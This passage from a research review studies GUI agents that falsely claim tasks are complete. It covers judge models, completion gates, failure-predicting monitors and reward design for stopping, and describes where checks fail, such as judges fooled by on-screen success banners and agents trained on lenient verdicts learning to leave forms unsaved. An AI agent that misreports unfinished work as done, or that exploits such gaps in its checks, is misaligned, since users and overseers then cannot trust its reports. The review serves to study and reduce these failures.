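Sun and colleagues trained two judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. They had several strong judges score a large collection of runs and kept the runs on which nearly all of them agreed. They trained the models on about 97,000 examples from this collection, then on about 3,100 more, mostly failed runs that looked successful. This second stage hardly changed how well the smaller model told successes from failures overall, but it made the model reject more runs. The larger model did about as well as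 the smaller one.

The table compares each of these methods with a judge that doesn't use it. In the second row, both judges use GPT-5.2.

| Method | Compared with | Test | Fail recall | Success recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grounded verification | The same model, GPT-4.1 mini, without it | About 1,300 runs | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Universal Verifier | WebJudge | 106 web runs | 74% → 92% | 71% → 69% |
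| OS-Shepherd-9B | The same model before training | All 1,019 runs | 60% → 86% | 99% → 87% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | The same model before training | Hard set | 14% → 58% | 98% → 66% |

A stricter judge is probably better for training, since training with the strictest judge in *ZeroGUI* produced the best agent. But Sun and colleagues evaluated OS-Shepherd as a judge without training an agent with it, so its effect on when agents stop is unknown.

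The judge in *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) sees only the task and the final screenshot. Sumyk and Kosovan tested five models as judges of three agents on 1,260 tasks in 42 built-in Mac applications. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 73%. When a judge rejected a run, the agent received its explanation and tried again, which raised success rates by an average of 27% relative to the initial rates. Sumyk and Kosovan don't report recall separately for successful and failed runs, so a reader can't tell whether the judges were too lenient. The models are also several generations old.

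### Shared mistakes and cost

Using several judges helps only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, a majority vote among three top judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much. At least one judge gave the right verdict for 99% of the runs, but voting doesn't show which one is right. Requiring every verdict to agree, as in *ZeroGUI*, has a larger effect, but it rejects more runs, including successful ones.

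Shared mistakes also limit the data behind OS-Shepherd. If every judge accepts the same failed run, the agreement rule keeps it in the training set as a success. Letting the judges reason for longer raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model tested and 0.4 points for the strongest, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

The most accurate judges are expensive at the scale training requires. Judging all 1,019 runs cost about $86 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $4,000, $2,300 and $68, respectively.

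Judges also do worse on long runs. When the researchers compared eight judges with *OSWorld*'s own checkers, agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, and the share of failed runs that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Some of these disagreements may be checker errors, since the checkers sometimes reject good work. But in tests by Kumar and colleagues, agents' own claims were also least reliable after long runs. An agent's "done" message and a judge's approval are therefore both weaker evidence on long runs.

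## How to check a task before stopping

A judge that reads a finished run can only accept or reject it, whereas an agent that checks its work before issuing the completion action can still press the button it forgot. Recent systems suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Turn the instruction into conditions that must hold at the end.
2. Carry out the commit step.
3. Wait for the screen to settle.
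4. Read the result again from a fresh page, the saved file or the database.
5. Have a separate check compare that result with the instruction.
6. If a condition fails, keep working or report that the task can't be done.

In the Save form example, the agent would first note that the stored payment term must be 14 days and that no other setting may change. It would press Save, wait, leave the settings page and open it again. If the page then shows 30 days, the task isn't finished, even if a green banner appeared. Most of the systems below combine several of these steps, so their results rarely show how much any one step contributes.

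### Conditions that must hold at the end

An agent can carry out every step of its plan and still miss the result, so finishing the plan is a poor test of completion. VLAA-GUI, a system Han and colleagues built to prevent early stopping, has the agent write one to three success criteria at the start. Each describes something visible, such as the state of a switch or a file name in a folder. If the instruction gives an exact value, such as a font size of 11, the agent must later quote that value from the screen or a program's output rather than judge by how the text looks.

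*ComponentBench*, a test of individual interface controls, also lists wrong results that are close to the right one, so that its checkers reject them. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for supervising GUI agents, adds two conditions. The checker must find evidence that the agent made the change, and protected fields must still have their old values. The second condition would catch the unwanted changes that spoiled many runs in BREAKINGWEB. The first can be too strict, because if a user wants a term of 14 days and it is already 14, the agent doesn't need to change it.

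Explicit success criteria help agents complete tasks more reliably. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote *OSWorld* instructions to state the criteria and ran each task three times. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for an agent using GPT-5, and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they took the criteria from the benchmark's own evaluation scripts, which an agent doesn't normally have, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can write good criteria themselves.

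### Committing and waiting

In *ComponentBench* (2026), some tasks count as complete only after the agent presses Apply, Save, OK or Confirm, while in others the change takes effect immediately. An agent that can't tell whether a change needs confirming can usually press Save anyway, but it should look for an existing order before placing the order again.

This works only if the agent can see the earlier order. In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich (2026) tested CommitJIT, a program from Abrich's own company that supervises GUI agents. An early version of the paper reported that unsupervised agents, restarted after a crash, saved a record twice in 10 of 16 runs. Those agents received only the page's links and form controls, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. When Abrich repeated the test with the page's text included, none of the 32 unsupervised runs produced a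 duplicate.

After the commit step, the agent has to wait for the result. A short fixed pause is unreliable because the time a screen takes to settle varies too much. VLAA-GUI instead has the agent wait and look again if nothing has changed, and its judge checks for open menus and loading indicators before accepting a task as complete.

A test for a stable screen can also be too sensitive. In 105 runs over a remote Windows desktop, CommitJIT stopped 40 without good reason, 13 of them because a text cursor hadn't settled or a compressed image was still sharpening.

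Waiting has little downside, but it probably prevents only a small share of false completions, since it hardly changed task success in Su and colleagues' experiment. The server can still reject a change after the screen has settled.

### Reading the result again

When saved and unsaved runs look identical on the screen, a check based on that screen passes both at the same rate. For such screens, Abrich shows that

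$$\Pr(\text{passed and wrong}) = \Pr(\text{passed}) \times \Pr(\text{wrong}).$$

A second model looking at the same screen has the same weakness as the agent, however well it reads images. Suppose a fifth of runs are unsaved but look the same on screen as saved ones. A check that passes 90% of saved and unsaved runs alike would wrongly approve 18% of all runs. A stricter check that passes only half would wrongly approve 10%, but it would also reject half of the runs that had succeeded.

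Abrich tested a small visual model on the final screenshots of 120 *OSWorld* runs. The model distinguished failures from successes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.523. (AUROC is the probability that a test ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is chance.) A version trained to compare the first and last screenshots reached 0.79 on 160 runs in programs that weren't in its training data. Abrich attributes roughly 45% of the failures in that second test to files, mail folders and settings that weren't visible in the screenshots. Large judges that also read the agent's actions do much better than this small model, but they don't have access to those files either.

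The remedy is to look somewhere else. Abrich ranks the possible places by how directly they show the stored result.

| Where to look | What it could reveal in the Save form | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same screen, after saving | An error message, or a form still marked as unsaved | A false success banner looks like proof |
| The record, closed and reopened | The old value of 30 | It takes more actions, and reloading some pages sends the form again |
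| A separate read-only session | A value that only the first browser session was showing | It needs a second login |
| The file, database or programming interface | The stored value itself | It needs access, and knowledge of where the value is |

Reopening a page helps only if it is the right page. On 24 runs of hospital-administration tasks, rereading a single tab lowered false completions from 70.8% to 45.8% of runs, though Abrich's count includes completed tasks that broke a policy. But the single-tab check also led CommitJIT to reject five correct runs whose evidence was spread over several tabs. The check must also match the whole value, because "$500" occurs inside "$5000" and a page may contain a 14 that has nothing to do with payment terms.

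*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a case in which one agent checked another's claim to have switched on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The recorded screenshots were inconclusive, so the checking agent opened the system menu and then ran commands to read the setting. It concluded that the task had failed.

Checking stored data can correct judgments that are too lenient or too strict. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other judges approved the run, but the *VeriCUA* checker found the extra clips in the program's media store. In another case, the same two judges marked a successful run as failed, although the playback database showed the items in the requested order.

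Whether such a query is possible depends mostly on who controls the software. On a user's own computer, a checker can often read documents, settings and local databases. Wei and colleagues wrote queries that return preferences, bookmarks, browsing history and plug-ins as well as document contents. A company that runs its own accounting program can query the server. A customer of an online shop usually has to reopen the order page, unless the shop offers a programming interface.

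For some tasks, the screen is the best evidence. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives image editing, page layout and chart appearance as examples. You can confirm from a spreadsheet file which cells a chart uses, but you have to look at the chart to see whether its labels overlap.

### VLAA-GUI's gate and judge

VLAA-GUI checks completion twice. In one check, which Han and colleagues call the completion gate, the agent goes through its criteria at every step and decides which ones the screen and recent history support. It can propose to stop only when all of them hold and the screen is stable. Because the agent uses its own list of criteria, the gate won't catch a requirement that the agent left out.

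The agent's proposal to stop then goes to a judge, a separate call to the same model with stricter instructions. The judge reads the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history. It must reject the proposal unless it finds direct evidence for every requirement, including visible confirmation of any save or sent message. If the judge approves but also lists a missing step or writes something like "not sure", the software turns the approval into a rejection. After a rejection, the agent receives the judge's reasons and continues working.

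Han and colleagues illustrate this with a task in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress, in which the user wanted a barely visible slide number changed to red. The agent edited one master slide, the template that controls how other slides look, and issued "done". The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file unsaved. The agent then asked a search tool for help, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and found a second one. It changed the number's colour on both and issued "done" again.

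The number was now red, but the judge rejected the claim a second time because the agent still hadn't saved the file. The judge accepted the claim only after the agent pressed Ctrl+S. The first rejection had already mentioned the unsaved file, so telling the agent once wasn't enough to make it save.

Han and colleagues measured the effect by running 361 *OSWorld* tasks with the gate and judge switched on and off. The last column shows how many failures still ended in a false claim with both on.

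| Model | Step limit | False completions, off → on | Success rate, off → on | Failures that ended in a false claim, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 105 → 91 | 68.8% → 71.7% | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 98 → 86 | 68.5% → 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 102 → 100 | 67.3% → 68.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 97 → 72 | 66.0% → 63.1% | 52.6% |

With Sonnet and 100 steps, the check worked as intended. Based on the published accuracy figures, correct completion claims rose from about 240 to 252 while false ones fell by 14, so some runs that would have ended wrongly probably went on to succeed. Still, more than nine in ten of the remaining failures ended with a false claim that had passed both the gate and the judge. With Gemini and 100 steps, the change from 102 to 100 is too small to mean much.

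The 50-step result for Gemini shows why false completions alone aren't enough to judge a check. False completions fell by a quarter, but correct claims also fell, from about 233 to 212, and the success rate dropped by 2.9 percentage points. Failed runs that didn't end in a false claim rose from about 24 to 65. Han and colleagues explain that Gemini already needs more actions than Sonnet, and checking uses up some of the limited number it has. With only 15 steps, the check lowered Gemini's success rate by 11.3 points.

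This could still be worthwhile for someone who would rather receive an unfinished task than a false report that it is done. At 50 steps, the share of Gemini's "done" messages that were correct rose from 70.6% to 74.6%, so about a quarter would still be wrong.

With the same step limit, the gate and judge raised the same Gemini model's success rate from 51.3% to 60.4% on the 154 tasks of WindowsAgentArena, another desktop benchmark, which runs on Windows. The rate rose from 11.6% to 32.6% on office tasks but fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on media tasks. A developer can't safely predict the effect on one set of programs from results on another.

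Checking is also expensive. On a sample of 60 *OSWorld* tasks, adding the gate and judge to a basic agent raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3 and roughly tripled the number of model calls. The recorded cost per task rose from at least $0.14 to at least $0.72, while the success rate rose by about two points. The full system, which also searches for instructions and breaks out of loops, cost less than half as much as the version that added only the check, apparently because it reached a good result sooner.

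The judge still relies on the screen and the recorded history. Under its instructions, a pop-up success message counts as confirmation of a save, so it would accept a false "Settings saved" banner. *MMG2Skill* (2026) reports an error of this kind in a system that reads an agent's run and decides whether another attempt is needed. On GUI tasks, about 74% of the system's success verdicts were right. In one essay-submission task, it judged an attempt successful because of superficial signs of completion, although the attempt scored zero.

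### Judges that gather their own evidence

A separate judge is more useful if it can inspect the machine directly. The StateAct system has a "finish gate" that receives only the user's instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's plan or reasoning. The gate has to find the file or database that the task concerns, and evidence in a side file that the agent made for itself doesn't count. It can send the agent back to work up to three times.

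In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all of them, but the gate read the calendar's own data and found only eight. The gate reliably catches errors like this, where part of the output is missing, unsaved or in the wrong place.

The gate does much worse when the output exists but contains a wrong value. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that reached it. To find a wrong total, a checker has to work out the right one, which can mean repeating much of the task. The gate did this once for a customer database, where it checked 40 records against their sources and found that one came from an outdated entry. StateAct completed 26.9% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 20.6% for the same model working from screenshots, but most of that gain probably comes from letting the agent work through code.

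A checker that can only see the screen can still take new screenshots. A different system, also called *VeriCUA* (2026), gives its judge a list of criteria and a helper agent that looks for evidence on each one. If the helper finds nothing, the judge falls back on the last screenshots of the original run, so it can again mistake a visible element for a finished task.

Checking more often isn't necessarily safer. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection in a run of 25 steps is

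$$1-(1-0.05)^{25} \approx 72\%.$$

With two checks, the figure would be about 10%. Abrich therefore recommends checking at the few points where the agent changes stored data. These checks can catch a failed save, but they will miss a price that the agent misread twenty steps earlier unless the checker goes back to the source.

Strict checks can leave correct work unconfirmed, even when there are few of them. In 52 runs on hospital-administration tasks, CommitJIT cut false completions from 32 to one. It also cut the number of correct runs that it confirmed as complete from 20 to six, because it passed 45 of the 52 runs to a person, including 17 that were correct. On 16 tasks in business-management software, false completions fell from five to none and confirmed successes rose from 11 to 13, although with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance.

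### After a rejection

Rejecting an agent's claim that it is done helps only if the agent then does something different. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) built a judge modelled on VLAA-GUI's for Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model small enough to run locally. The agent issued "done" again after 73.4% of rejections, and the average success rate fell from 35.3% to 34.2%.

One way to check a task is to ask the agent for its next action several times. When it proposes to stop, the software samples four more answers from the same screen and history, and ends the run only if they all agree. If any answer is a different action, such as a click, the agent continues with one of those actions, so it gets a concrete next step instead of written criticism that it may not be able to use.

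With the small model OpenCUA-7B and a limit of 100 steps, this vote reduced false completions from an average of 241 to 172 in 361 tasks and raised the success rate from 26.1% to 30.6%. The number of runs that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65. A simple majority vote reduced false completions only to 232.

The vote measures the agent's consistency and doesn't check whether the file is saved. Qwen3-VL-8B's votes on stopping agreed 88% of the time, so Lee and Choi didn't use the vote with that model. When they combined the vote with a loop detector on the 30B model, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, but false completions also rose, from 97 to 105. Runs that had been stuck in loops could now continue, and some of them ended with the agent wrongly claiming the task was done.

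An agent should report failure when no useful next action exists. If a server requires a term of at least 15 days, for example, it will reject a 14-day term however often the agent presses Save. Agents rarely stop in such cases unless told to. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on phone screens paired with impossible instructions, such as pressing a delete button to save a file. GPT-5 correctly ended the task in 4.4% of cases where the instruction contradicted itself and in 1.1% of cases where it didn't match the screen.

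A short prompt to check first whether a task is possible raised those rates to 50.6% and 48.4%, without lowering success on possible tasks. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the internal activations of open models whenever the activations resembled the pattern for an impossible instruction. Together with the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's correct stops from under 10% to 84% and 71%, while its success on possible tasks fell by one point. Four smaller models lost about one to five points.

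Each of these tests covers a single decision, and the conflict was in the instruction or on the screen. If a server rejects an agent's save, the agent must first discover the problem. Still, the results suggest that developers should define reporting failure as an acceptable way to end a task. The prompt in Kumar and colleagues' pipeline discouraged reporting failure.

### An alarm that ignores the claim

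Kumar and colleagues' alarm, CURA, monitors how a run is going instead of checking its result. It tracks how much text the model writes, phrases such as "going in circles", unusual timing, and how the screen changes. It adds up signs of trouble from step to step and goes off when the total passes a limit set from successful runs.

On the 361 *OSWorld* tasks, the alarm caught 42.3% of failures and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. That amounts to about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Half of the correct alarms came at least 31 steps before the end of the run. The alarm works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that use several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in the media player or document editor, where failed runs tended to be short and end in a confident claim. An agent that types 14, forgets to save and stops would probably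 not set it off.

The alarm is more useful for calling in help than for ending runs. In one test with a slightly looser limit, stopping every run at the alarm lowered the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. In another test, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 failed tasks and had a stronger model step in when the alarm sounded. The stronger model stepped in during 38 runs, and 23 of the 70 tasks then succeeded.

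*StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor for a similar job. The monitor learns from completed runs to predict failure from the agent's last three actions and their results. Its training also includes a label for the last steps of successful runs, but in use the monitor acts only on its prediction of failure. It can therefore end a hopeless run early, but it doesn't help the agent recognise a finished one.

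### Training an agent when to stop

Training could teach agents when to stop. A reward that records only success or failure gives the same score to an agent that stopped one click early and one that wandered for fifty steps. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) distinguishes these failures by comparing each failed run with a successful one, finding where the two runs diverge, and estimating how many wasted steps follow. In one example, an agent that was supposed to change a theme stopped at the Theme option without changing the theme.

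This gives the model more to learn from than scoring every failure as zero. But the method finds where a run diverged by comparing what the agent observed, so it has trouble with a missed save when the screen looks the same either way. Labeling such a run as a failure would still require a checker that reads the file.

The size of the reward for stopping matters too. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the best measurements, though they are for an image-generating model, not a GUI agent. The model draws a picture, can revise it over several rounds, and ends with "DONE". In one version of the training, stopping on a wrong picture lost the model 0.5 points and stopping on a right one earned nothing extra, and final accuracy was 82%.

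In a second version, the researchers added a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty for editing one that was already correct. Accuracy fell to 79%, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were incorrect pictures that the model had marked as done. The change lowered the confidence at which stopping broke even from 100% to 50%, so the model stopped on pictures it could still have repaired.

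A developer training a GUI agent might therefore penalise false completions without adding a bonus for correct ones. The comparison with picture editing is limited, because an extra edit is harmless but an extra click can place a second order. GUI agents may also need some penalty for continuing after success, though this could encourage them to stop earlier.

The VLAA-GUI check roughly tripled a basic agent's model calls on every task, while a trained agent needs no extra call when it stops. But training requires access to the model's weights and, even for a modest run, about 51,200 verdicts on whether attempts succeeded. If those verdicts come from a judge that accepts unsaved forms, the agent will learn to leave forms unsaved. A developer who uses a closed commercial model can't retrain it, but can still add a prompt, a second reading of the file, or a separate judge.
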